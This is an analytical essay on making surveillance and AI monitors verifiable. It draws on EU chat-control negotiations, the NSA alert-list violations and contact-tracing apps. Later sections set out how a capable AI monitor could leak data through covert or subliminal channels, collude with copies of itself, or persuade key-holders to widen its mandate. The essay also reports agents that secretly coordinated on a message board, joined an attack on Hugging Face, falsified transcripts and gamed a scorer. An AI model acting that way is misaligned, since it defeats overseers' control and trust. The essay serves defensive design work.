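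The temporary rules from 2021 that let companies scan voluntarily expired on 3 April 2026, after the Parliament rejected an extension by 307 votes to 306. On 9 July, more members voted against the Council's new version than for it, but rejecting it required an absolute majority of 360. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* reports the vote as 314 to 276, while Mondaq gives 311 to 228. The Parliament secured amendments, and Mediafax's *Platformele pot scana din nou conținut cu abuzuri asupra copiilor* reports that the new interim rules were adopted on 23 July.

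These rules again allow voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028. They exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, including messages that a phone has yet to encrypt, which rules out on-phone scanning of the kind Apple had planned. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* says a person must verify every suspected case before a company forwards it. Kosmo says this overstates the requirement and that the explicit duty applies in particular to new material and suspected grooming. If so, the rules require human confirmation where the model's judgement matters most. Human review protects people from false accusations, but it also means a stranger has to look at their private messages.

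### The dispute over judicial approval

Negotiations over the permanent regulation were due to end on 8 December 2026. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* describes the positions as of June. The Commission wanted to require services to search all users' content, the Parliament wanted to require them to search only suspects' content, and the member states wanted scanning to be voluntary. The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted content. The member states' own legal service considered it unlawful to scan communications without suspicion.

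*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that another round of talks in late September brought no agreement on private chats. In late November the Parliament still insisted on targeted searches with a judge's permission, and the Council and the Commission disagreed, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

heise online's *Chat scanning* describes a leaked proposal of 27 November from Ireland, which held the Council presidency. It would make the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent and, as a supposed concession to the Parliament, also allow compulsory detection orders. These would cover known and new material, and could apply to individual users or to parts of a service. Negotiators would consider adding grooming later. Each of these steps would be an expansion, and the last would have a place reserved for it in advance.

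According to Freilich's *Chatkontrolle*, an article in a partisan magazine, the presidency considered the Parliament's conditions incompatible with the position of most member states. It feared that companies would scan much less if they needed approval, and that investigators would find less new material and fewer cases of ongoing abuse. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on 2 December that important points were still unresolved.

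The 594 scientists who had called for judicial approval published their letter the day before. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* quotes their view that perceptual hashing is "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". They therefore object even to the simplest form of scanning. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports their view that nobody can currently build a reliable system for detecting new material and grooming with error rates below a few per cent. At 2%, a system would wrongly flag about 200,000 of 10 million innocent conversations. F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle* reports that they also warn that attackers could trigger false accusations against hundreds of thousands of users, and that governments could use the same system to find critical memes.

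Child-safety groups had already answered much of this before the letter appeared. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to remove abuse images from the internet, had dismissed similar technical objections as "misconceptions", according to TechRadar. His colleague Hannah Swirsky said in July that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem. In Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool’s joke* (2026), 247 organisations call detection at scale "indispensable". In *We Are Those Children* (2023), the survivors' group Phoenix 11 complained that, as far as it could tell, scientists had drafted an earlier statement without consulting survivors.

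The arithmetic supports the scientists' position on false accusations. Suppose a judge approves the scanning of 1,000 suspects, of whom 100 are guilty, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people. It would produce about one false flag, so if it also caught all 100 guilty suspects, about 99% of its flags would be correct. The same classifier would flag 10,000 innocent people if it scanned 10 million. An order to scan "parts of a service" could still produce most of those false flags if the parts are large.

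But the child-safety groups are right that a judge can approve a search only if someone is already under suspicion, and scanning is often what raises the suspicion, so limiting scans to suspects would miss offenders whom nobody has reported. Member states also doubted in June that compulsory scans of suspects would add much, because the police can already request suspects' data from services. A voluntary search for known images, with published error rates, seems easier to defend than a search for grooming, but that also depends on whether the scientists are right about the hashes. Judicial approval also limits only whose messages a classifier examines, and a judge would find it as hard as anyone else to establish what the classifier reacts to.

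### How to get better evidence

A committed test set helps because the model's developer cannot prepare for it. The inspectorate could collect conversations about nerve agents and about topics the monitor must ignore, such as protests and strikes, and publish a commitment to them before the developer submits the model. It could then run the tests and publish the results. If the monitor flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen conversations about protests, the inspectorate can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than one in a thousand such conversations. People who fear they are targets could contribute test material. A journalist's photographs would probably have exposed a hidden search for that journalist in the photo-scanning test. But the inspectorate has to change the set for each new model, and the tests cannot reveal a target nobody thought of or a backdoor that needs a secret key.

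Simpler functions are easier to inspect. Jain and colleagues think older image hashes, which follow fixed rules, would be harder to subvert than trained ones, though not immune. But the older hashes match images less accurately and could produce millions more false matches.

A simple filter can still limit a complex model. If the monitor's model may read only conversations that contain at least one of the authority's 50,000 chemical names and code words, it cannot flag a conversation about a protest that contains none of them, whatever it has learned. If 1% of conversations pass the filter, the model reads 100,000 a day instead of 10 million. The filter would miss people who avoid the listed words, and the inspectorate would have to check that nobody had added a protest-related word such as "banner". Anyone allowed to see the list can make that check, which makes the filter the most useful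 of these remedies for a monitor with a technical target. It is less suited to detecting grooming, which has no comparable vocabulary.

Interpretability can help investigators follow up a suspicion. If tests suggest that the monitor reacts to religion, they can look inside the model for a feature that represents religion and see whether suppressing that feature changes the answers. The result is useful evidence about that suspicion but doesn't rule out others.

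To guard against a dishonest trainer, an outside body could train the model itself or demand proof that the developer had followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper shows that such a proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The verifier could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof helps only if the developer supplies nothing but computing power, because a developer who chooses the method and the data could build in a hidden target while following the procedure exactly.

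The authority could instead have two unconnected teams train separate models and require both models to flag a conversation before it is reported. A hidden target in one model would then have no effect unless the other model happened to flag the same conversations. But each team could now protect a favoured customer by training its own model not to flag that customer's conversations. To catch this, the inspectorate would have to review a sample of the conversations on which the two models disagree, and so read some private messages itself.

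## The gap between a mandate and a checkable rule

Even if the inspectorate learned exactly what the nerve-agent monitor reacts to, it would still have to decide whether the authority was allowed to look for that. A mandate is written in words, but signatures, proofs and enclaves need a predicate, a condition a machine can evaluate as true or false from the data it has.

### From a phrase to a predicate

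Some parts of a mandate are easy to turn into checkable rules. A machine can check "two named officials", "90 days" or "200 reports a day" just by comparing recorded values. In 1986 a team at Imperial College London turned parts of the British Nationality Act into rules a computer could run. In *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026), Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues describe newer systems that automate solar-panel permits in California and check cross-border payments against sanctions. They think such rules work best when the requirements are precise and measurable. Even then, they treat the written law as the authority and the computer version as an aid.

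The condition "only where there is reasonable suspicion" is neither precise nor measurable. Nobody can list in advance all the facts that bear on it, and a new fact can remove suspicion as well as add to it. A user who asks how fast a nerve agent kills looks suspicious until she mentions that she is writing instructions for a hospital's emergency department. A predicate works from a fixed set of inputs, so its author has to guess which facts will matter. The meaning of the phrase also changes over time, because when a court finds a search unreasonable, officials must judge later searches differently.

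Suppose the authority's mandate let officials open a flagged user's earlier conversations "only where there is reasonable suspicion that the user is trying to make a nerve agent". A programmer might propose any of these rules:

| Candidate rule | What it wrongly permits | What it wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|
| The user has named at least three chemicals on the authority's list | Opening the history of a pesticide chemist or a novelist | Opening the history of someone who uses code names |
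| The monitor's model puts the probability at 90% or more | Opening the history of someone who pasted in a lecture that the model misjudges | Opening the history of someone who spreads the work over ten conversations, each rated at 30% |
| A trained official has signed a statement giving at least two reasons | Any search for which an official signs two vague reasons | An urgent search based on one overwhelming fact, such as a user's announcement that the agent is ready |

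The ten conversations rated at 30% reveal a serious gap. If they were independent, the chance that at least one was genuine would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%. Conversations by one person are hardly independent, but together they could still justify suspicion. A rule that added up the ratings would flag this user, but it would also flag many toxicology students. It would also require the monitor to keep a rating for every unflagged conversation, which the mandate forbids.

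Combining the rules doesn't solve the problem. Requiring all three reduces wrong permissions but adds wrong refusals, and accepting any one does the reverse.

The signed statement is still the best of the three, because a person makes the judgement and the machine checks only that they have made it. The statement's value then depends on how carefully officials read and whether every search goes through the check. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a rule of this kind.

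### The NSA's alert list

From May 2006 the NSA collected records of most calls handled by certain American telephone companies, with the approval of a court that meets in secret. The records gave the numbers, time and length of each call but not what anyone said. Staff could search them only by phone number, and only if known facts supported a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to particular terrorist groups. Activities protected by the First Amendment, such as speech and worship, could not be the only grounds for suspecting an American. Designated officials decided which numbers met the standard, and a database recorded their decisions.

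The agency also had an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts, and software compared this list with the new records every day. According to an order of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009), the list contained 17,835 numbers in January 2009, and officials had approved only 1,935 of them, about 11%. The NSA had been making these forbidden comparisons since 2006, while assuring the court in its reports that every foreign number on the list met the standard.

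The agency explained that some staff had understood the court's limits on "archived data" to apply only after records reached certain databases. The court replied that this reading "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive records and so could have made the rule optional. The agency's lawyers had approved the process, which resembled one the agency used for data under looser rules. The lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, but nobody corrected it. The agency's own review, NSA (2009), found no single cause and attributed the problem mainly to a lack of shared understanding among its technical, legal, operational and oversight staff.

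In another violation, 31 analysts searched the records over five days in April 2008 with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. They did not realise which records they were searching. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. Two analysts then used another 280 unchecked numbers. An automated tool also searched the records until February 2009 and merged the results with other data, so its users could not tell where the results came from.

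Even the first attempt to repair the alert list failed. For a few days in January 2009, the agency replaced the list with the numbers marked "approved" in its database. About 600 of those were American numbers that had never received the required legal review, and 46 of them produced alerts.

In February the NSA added a software block that rejected manual searches with unapproved numbers. The court did not consider this enough. It pointed out that a filter in another NSA programme had stopped working in July 2008 and the agency had not noticed until January. On 2 March the court prohibited intelligence searches of the phone records unless it had approved each one, with an exception for imminent threats to life.

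In September 2009, the court again let the NSA approve numbers itself. Edward Snowden's leaks made the programme public in 2013, and President Obama then required court approval for each number. In 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. The telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request only those connected to an approved search term.

According to the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), this narrower programme cost over $100 million in three years. Errors recurred despite the NSA's efforts to fix them, and the programme was dormant when the board reported. The new arrangement did at least remove the central archive, so mistakes could no longer expose every customer's calls to a search.

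### Which tool would have caught it?

Requiring digitally signed approvals would have stopped the 15,900 unapproved numbers only if the alert software had checked the signatures. Its designers thought the suspicion rule did not yet apply to incoming records, so they might have left the check out.

Encryption with controlled release of the keys, as in Google's system for usage statistics, would have been more useful. If only listed programs could decrypt the phone records, the alert software and the other automated tool would both have had to be on the list. The court could then have asked what each one did. This would have addressed the agency's main weakness, that nobody knew everything that had access to the data.

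Logs alone did not help. One NSA database recorded every search by analysts, but the compliance office did not audit those searches before 2009 because it did not know that the database existed. (Later checks found no improper searches in it.)

The court could have exposed the false reports by requiring each one to come with a zero-knowledge proof that every number compared with the records had a valid signed approval. The NSA could not have produced such a proof in August 2006, so the false description would probably have been discovered more than two years earlier.

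The system could have required a second signature from a lawyer for the American numbers that lacked legal review. The review also found that about 200 analysts at the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center could open a database containing search results. This practice began before the court's first order, and nobody had changed it to comply. Labels on the results would have helped with this problem.

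No tool would have settled what the words meant. For example, the NSA treated approval of one identifier as approval of others it had linked to the same person, although the court had never ruled on whether those others met the standard. And if engineers had written their own reading of "archived data" into the rule, the system could have produced a valid proof for every forbidden comparison. Gabbay's proposed certificates have the same limit.

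A court could reduce this risk by ruling on examples as well as wording. In 2006 the NSA could have asked the court, "May we compare an unapproved number with a record that arrived this morning?" A "no" would have exposed the misunderstanding before the programme started. The nerve-agent monitor's key-holders could do the same with a hundred borderline cases, although new kinds of cases would still arise.

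### TraceTogether and the value of a promise

Singapore introduced its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones running it exchanged codes with other phones nearby, and only the government could convert the codes into phone numbers. People who tested positive for Covid-19 gave the government their stored codes so that it could find their contacts. Several ministers promised that the government would use the data only for contact tracing.

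On 4 January 2021, a minister of state told parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data under the Criminal Procedure Code (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). According to the think tank CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, the same applied to the national check-in system and to a tracing device for migrant workers. On 5 January, ministers said that the police had used the data once, in a murder investigation, and would use it only for very serious offences (Malay Mail, 2021). In a speech published by the opposition Workers' Party (2021), a member of parliament recalled that the minister responsible for the project had admitted forgetting about the Code when he gave his assurance.

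The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) listed several safeguards, including a secure platform and a rule that only authorised officers could use the data, and only for authorised purposes. None of them prevented police access, because the Code made a criminal investigation an authorised purpose. An auditor could have confirmed that every safeguard worked while the police read data that people had provided for their health.

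The law minister, K. Shanmugam, explained that police powers cover any information that another written law does not exclude, according to The Online Citizen's *TraceTogether data may be produced in court if relevant to case* (2021). A minister's assurance was not a written law, so it did not limit those powers. In February parliament passed a law restricting police use of TraceTogether data to seven categories of serious offence. This was stronger protection than a promise, but a later parliament could amend the law, and the government still held the data.

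The contact-tracing system that Apple and Google released in 2020, which Germany and Switzerland used, was instead limited by its design. Each phone created a new random key every day, broadcast short-lived codes derived from it, and stored the codes it received from other phones. People who tested positive could upload their own recent keys, but not the codes they had received. Every other phone downloaded these keys, derived the codes from them and checked for matches among the codes it had stored. The central server therefore never held a record of who had met whom, and a police order to its operator could not produce a list of contacts.

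The police could still seize a phone, but the codes on it did not identify anyone by name. The drawback of this privacy was that health officials also could not see who had infected whom.

A structural limit is not permanent either, since Apple and Google could have changed the design with an update. Abelson and colleagues make the same point about phones that scan for illegal images, which would need only a software update to scan voice, text and video. But an update cannot recover contacts that nobody recorded. A government that already holds the data can break its promise about all of it at once, while one that doesn't has to start collecting, which gives people a chance to notice and object. For the same reason, deleting the nerve-agent monitor's unflagged conversations protects users better than promising not to search them.

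### How monitoring can drift

A monitor can also gain power without anyone breaking a promise or a rule. The argument has four premises:

1. The principal judges the monitor mainly by the incidents it catches or misses.
2. More data, longer retention or broader questions would help it catch more.
3. The watched parties bear most of the cost of extra monitoring, and the principal does not count that cost.
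4. The monitor, or whoever runs it, can influence the mandate, for example by reporting what it would have needed to catch a missed case.

If all four are true, the monitor will tend to favour a broader mandate and will sometimes get one. A proof of compliance would never reveal a problem, because each expansion would already be part of the mandate when the monitor used it.

Shanmugam's defence of police access fits the first premise. He asked parliament to imagine how a murder victim's family would react if the police chose not to seek information that TraceTogether held. Chaudhri and colleagues describe a similar bias among regulators, who tend to add rules and rarely remove them because they are often blamed more for allowing something harmful than for forbidding something useful. This seems plausible, although they don't measure the bias.

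Suppose the nerve-agent monitor catches eight of the day's ten real cases. Access to users' stored files would raise this to nine but add 100 false reports. If the authority counts only catches, the monitor improves. If it also subtracts a penalty for each false report, the change is worthwhile only if each penalty is less than a hundredth of the value of a catch. But this score still leaves out the millions of people whose files the monitor would read without reporting them. Someone would have to set a penalty for that reading too, and there is no obvious way to choose one.

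One objection is that extra data often makes a monitor worse. The NSA removed some numbers from its systems because they had little value for analysis and cluttered the results. This objection is weaker for an AI monitor, which can handle far more data, but people still have to deal with its false reports.

A second objection to the drift argument is that monitoring sometimes shrinks. The NSA's phone-records programme became narrower in 2015 and later went dormant. Drift is therefore a tendency that costs, scandals or new laws can overcome, though in this case that took more than a decade. As early as 2009, the court had demanded evidence of the programme's value. The government had cited 275 reports to the FBI and three preliminary investigations, but the court answered that merely opening an investigation did not seem particularly significant.

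The nerve-agent monitor's developers could cause drift by comparing versions and repeatedly choosing the one that catches the most, if versions with more data usually catch more. This could happen even though the monitor is roughly a fixed model with no memory and no say in its mandate, and so arguably cannot want anything from it.

The evidence for AI systems is indirect. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep more options open. Access to more data can be such an option, but the theorem concerns perfect decision-makers and is weak evidence of how trained models behave. OpenAI's agents did exploit flaws in their rewards, which suggests that a score based only on catches would be risky. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the July 2026 incident, which fits the pattern of expanding after a missed incident,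 but people made that decision, and it was probably right.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI monitors seek wider mandates. Such an experiment would be easy to set up. Researchers could let a monitor request extra data, reward one version only for what it catches, penalize another for everything it reads, and compare how often each makes a request.

### Does safer monitoring lead to more monitoring?

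Optimists such as Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the original paper on structured transparency, expect better tools to provide the same security with less intrusion. In his AI Prospects essay, Drexler writes that the trend towards more monitoring "seems unstoppable". If he is right, the realistic choice is between well-designed and badly designed monitoring.

Abelson and colleagues disagree. They call scanning on people's phones "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed" and want it banned wherever the law forbids bulk interception. They expect courts to widen the use of scanning. Once phones can block child abuse images, a court might order that they also block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners might then sue to have their material blocked too. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway argued that cryptography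 shifts power and that researchers share responsibility for who gains it. He criticised methods such as differential privacy for assuming that some organisation will hold everybody's data, because he feared that privacy tools make such collection look acceptable.

The disagreement depends partly on numbers nobody knows. If the tools make each monitoring system 90% less intrusive but ten times as many systems get approval, total intrusion stays the same. The disagreement also depends on the worst case, since a government that seized ten times as many systems would have more power, even if each one had been harmless before.

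The NSA case supports the critics on one point, because the safeguards helped to justify a collection that they then failed to control. The court wrote that it would ordinarily have refused the collection, since nearly all the records concerned people who were not under investigation. It approved the programme because the government called it vital and because strict rules limited access. In 2009 it concluded that those rules had "never functioned effectively". An optimist can answer that the rules were mostly written procedures, and that technical enforcement might have made the NSA follow them.

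Apple's experience is a counterexample, because careful cryptography did not make people accept its photo scanner. But Apple published its design before using it, which gave people a chance to object that the users of a secret programme don't have.

The tools in this field can keep a monitor within the limits its principal authorised, but they cannot ensure that the public would accept those limits. Even if the NSA had followed every rule, it would still have collected the call records of millions of people not suspected of anything. The rules also let analysts follow calls up to three steps from each approved number. If each number led to 75 new ones, the third step alone would include 75³ = 421,875 numbers. The public could not challenge that rule for the first seven years because they did not know it existed.

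## Capable AI monitors: covert channels, collusion and persuasion

The NSA's staff exceeded their mandate mainly because they misunderstood it. The nerve-agent monitor could pose a different risk if it were a capable AI system whose training had left it with aims of its own, such as protecting one customer. Even if everyone understood its mandate, the enclave and the proofs were sound, and three of five key-holders had to approve every change, it could try to pass information out through its permitted reports, collude with the AI systems that check it, or persuade the key-holders to widen its mandate. The evidence about these risks comes from theory, from AI agents in other roles and from experiments on ordinary people.

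### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but there is usually no sign when it leaks the data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open later. Others use features the system needs anyway. The owner has to see the bill for each run, so the program could encode data in the amount. It could also vary its load on the machine, and another program on the same machine could read the pattern from the changes in speed. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the load a covert channel, because nobody meant the load to carry information.

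Under his strict rules for confinement, the program must keep no memory from one run to the next. Every other program it calls must be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. The customer must also determine what goes into each remaining channel. For example, the customer could work out the bill in advance from a published price list, as companies do with purchase orders, and the owner could then only accept or refuse the job.

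Under the memory rule, the nerve-agent monitor retains nothing between conversations, so it cannot collect facts about one user for weeks and then release them. The rule also prevents it from noticing a user who spreads work on a weapon over ten conversations.

Designers also have to find all the channels. Lampson thought their number was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to slow the system down unreasonably. Lampson had already mentioned a less demanding alternative, accepting some leakage and limiting the amount.

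### Messages hidden in signatures

Cryptography can itself provide a hidden channel. In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, Simmons (1984) imagined two prisoners who may exchange messages only if the warden can read them. The warden lets them attach a code to each message to prove who wrote it. Simmons showed that they can use part of this code to communicate secretly, and he called this a subliminal channel.

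Hiding a message reduces the prisoners' protection against forgery. Simmons explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that hiding l bits in an authentication code of r bits leaves r − l bits of protection. With a 20-bit code, a forger who guesses has about one chance in a million. If the prisoners use 8 of those bits for a hidden message, the forger's chance rises to one in 4,096. The visible message stays the same, and even detecting the channel can be about as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

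Simmons discovered the problem in a planned system for verifying disarmament, in which missiles would move among many silos to hide their locations. The other side's devices were supposed to confirm how many silos were occupied without revealing which ones. With 1,000 silos, ten hidden bits could identify one. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), Simmons wrote that the plan was dropped because of its cost, not because of this flaw.

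### Limiting what can leak

A free choice among N equally valid options carries at most log₂ N bits. If the monitor can word a report in 256 equally valid ways, its choice of wording can carry up to 8 bits. Over 1,000 reports a day, it can carry 8,000 bits, enough to identify 333 of the day's 10 million conversations. This limit holds whatever code the monitor and its reader use, so an inspectorate can calculate it without discovering the code.

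The nerve-agent monitor may send only 200 reports a day, but wording is not its only free choice.

| Free choice | Most it can carry per day | Defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, with 256 versions of each report | 1,600 bits | A fixed form | Officials get no explanation of an unusual case |
| The order of 200 reports | About 1,250 bits | Sorting them by a fixed rule | Almost none |
| The minute in which each report leaves | About 2,100 bits | Sending them all at a fixed time | An urgent report may wait a day |
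| The random numbers used for encryption, at 256 bits per report | 51,200 bits | A reverse firewall | Another machine, which someone else must run |
| Which conversations to flag | About 3,400 bits | Proofs that the approved model gave each answer | Computing time, and no protection against a signal learned in training |

Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* defines a timing channel as one that conveys information by when something happens rather than what happens. Sending reports every hour would shorten the wait but leave only about eight slots in each batch, so reports would queue if real cases rose suddenly. The enclave would again have to fill unused slots with dummy reports.

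Signatures are easier to deal with because designers can choose a scheme in which each text has only one valid signature. The toy RSA signature has this property, since 14 is the only number from 0 to 32 that passes the check for the hash 5. Zero-knowledge proofs need random numbers, but the inspectorate can check each proof and pass on only whether it was valid.

Encryption needs random numbers too. In 2015 Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed the cryptographic reverse firewall, a separate machine that replaces the randomness in outgoing messages. In a small example, everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The officials' private key is 6, and their public key consists of 5 and the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. To encrypt the report 10, the monitor picks a random number, say 3, and sends the remainders of 5³ and 10 × 8³, which are 10 and 14. The firewall picks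 its own random number, say 4, multiplies the first number by 5⁴ and the second by 8⁴, and sends on the remainders, 17 and 5.

To decrypt the message, the officials raise 17 to the 6th power, which gives 12, and find the number that gives 5 when multiplied by 12. That number is 10, the original report. The numbers they received depend on 3 + 4, and the monitor did not know the 4, so its choice of 3 can no longer carry a signal.

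The firewall does not have the private key, so it cannot read the reports. It also cannot remove a signal from the report itself. Re-randomising would invalidate a signature on the encrypted message, so the enclave has to sign the report before encrypting it. The inspectorate should run the firewall, because the cloud company could otherwise switch it off.

The choice of whether to flag a conversation is the hardest to take away from the monitor, because making that choice is its purpose. If the key-holders fix the model, the instruction and any random numbers in advance, each conversation has only one correct answer, and a proof or a second run would expose any other answer. But a model could have learned during training to flag certain harmless conversations as a signal, and the proofs would not reveal this. Only the cap on reports and the officials who read them would then limit the signalling.

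### Copies of one model

Secure multi-party computation and threshold schemes both fail if enough participants collude, so both rely on what cryptographers call the non-collusion assumption. Their security proofs start from this assumption and provide no evidence for it.

When institutions hold shares of a key, their reasons not to collude come from outside the cryptography. A court and a civil-liberties group, for example, have different employers, duties and reputations, and each could gain by exposing the other. Copies of one AI model have none of these differences unless someone creates them. Because the copies have the same parameters, they tend to respond to the same request in the same way, even if they cannot communicate. If a model would misuse a key share in some situation, five copies holding one share each would probably all do so, and splitting the key would protect it little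 better than giving it to a single holder.

Giving the copies different instructions or evidence may make them less alike, but a designer would have to test this. Models from different companies are a better choice, but they have learned from much of the same text and may share weaknesses, so they should not count as fully independent without evidence that they are.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

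Separation between copies can fail, as it did among the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model.

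The agents set up the board in a shared software service that did not isolate its users from one another. The agents themselves were restricted, but the service they called could still carry messages between them. Lampson's rule about called programs was meant to prevent this kind of failure.

Some agents ran experiments for the group even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Agents often recognised that their actions were out of scope, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found one agent that refused outright to take part in the attack and none that alerted a person, although a few considered it.

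These agents were taking a test, not acting as monitors. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. Their deception was mostly meant to fool an automated scorer, and they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. The case is therefore weak evidence that an AI monitor would collude with its checkers. It is much better evidence that copies can find each other and divide up work without being told to, so the assumption that copies cannot communicate needs testing.

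About 7% of the transcripts in the investigation contained falsified entries, though the ones the investigators found were all small tests. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. An inspectorate would have the same doubt if it used a copy of the monitor to read the monitor's logs.

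### Collusion-free protocols

Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) asked in *Collusion-Free Protocols* whether a protocol could at least avoid giving cheats a new way to coordinate. In poker played over a network, for example, ordinary multi-party computation can deal the cards fairly and keep each hand private, but two players could hide information about their hands in the protocol's own messages. This seems unavoidable because earlier results showed that every secure protocol needs randomness, and that nobody can detect a well-hidden message once the visible one has enough randomness.

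Their solution is to use all the randomness before the game begins, when nobody has a hand to signal. Once the players have their cards, the others will accept only one possible message from each player's software at each step, apart from the player's own decision to bet, fold or change cards. The software proves that its message is the right one by attaching a zero-knowledge proof that has only one valid form.

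The proofs hide a player's secrets only if no accomplice knows the key used to make the proofs. The players therefore write random numbers for one another, seal them in physical envelopes and put all the envelopes on the table before anyone receives one. Each player's key depends on the numbers they receive, at least one of which comes from an honest player, so an accomplice cannot know the key in advance.

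This method works for any game with a limited number of players and steps, provided that everyone sees every action and the players have no other way to communicate. Lepinski and colleagues proved that without the envelopes, the limits on players and steps, or the public actions, some games have no collusion-free protocol. They acknowledge that players could still signal by timing their messages or by coughing.

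The nerve-agent monitor does not meet these conditions, because its flags are confidential and programs on shared machines can affect one another in many ways. Cryptographers later replaced the envelopes with a mediator through which all messages pass, and extended the result to any joint computation. The protocol gives cheating parties no extra way to communicate if the mediator is honest, and it keeps the ordinary guarantees of multi-party computation even if the mediator is dishonest. The inspectorate could be the mediator, much as it could run the reverse firewall.

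None of these protocols stops the players from agreeing on a strategy beforehand. People would have to meet to do that, whereas copies of one model may already share a strategy because they had the same training. Even if a collusion-free protocol kept two copies from telling each other what they had read, they could still act alike.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Joint approval also depends on the key-holders' judgement. A monitor that can explain its requests to them could persuade them to widen its mandate without breaking any rule or invalidating any proof.

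*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group had a neutral chat about something else.

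| Human persuaders | Preparation | Increase in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters from the same group after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research and seven of practice | 9.7 |

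The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. Their lead ranged from 8.2 points over the random laypeople to 4.1 over the coached debaters, who had studied the AI that beat them. No individual human did better than the AI average after the researchers accounted for chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

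The AI systems' persuasive advantage over coached debaters seems to come mainly from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead disappeared, and the number of checkable claims they made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

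### Would it work on officials?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested online volunteers giving opinions on open political questions, not people whose job was to approve access. A key-holder has a written mandate to apply, colleagues to consult and a reputation to lose, which suggests that key-holders would be harder to persuade. The donation experiment measured a real decision, but only £1 was at stake. A 13-point increase in agreement would change few decisions about requests that clearly exceed the mandate, and would matter most for borderline requests, where a holder is already close to approving.

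Other differences, however, could make a key-holder easier to persuade than the participants were. A key-holder may hear from the same monitor every week for years, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The participants could have heard other views on British politics elsewhere, but a key-holder may have no other source of information about the conversations the monitor has read. Expertise may not protect a key-holder much either, since the AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

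The numbers therefore do not apply to officials, but the finding that people struggle to recognise false claims in a fluent argument probably does, because key-holders have no special way of recognising them either.

### Forms, evidence and delay

Requiring requests to be made on a fixed form is the best-supported defence. The experiment suggests that restricting length and speed removes the AI's advantage over skilled people, though it changed both at once, so it cannot show which mattered more. The restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. A form that permits no conversation would restrict the AI further. It might have fields for the proposed wording, the number of people affected, the supporting log entries and the change's expiry date.

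The drawback is that an honest monitor cannot explain a threat that the form's designers did not foresee. Holders could instead put their questions to the inspectorate, which would look up the answers in the logs.

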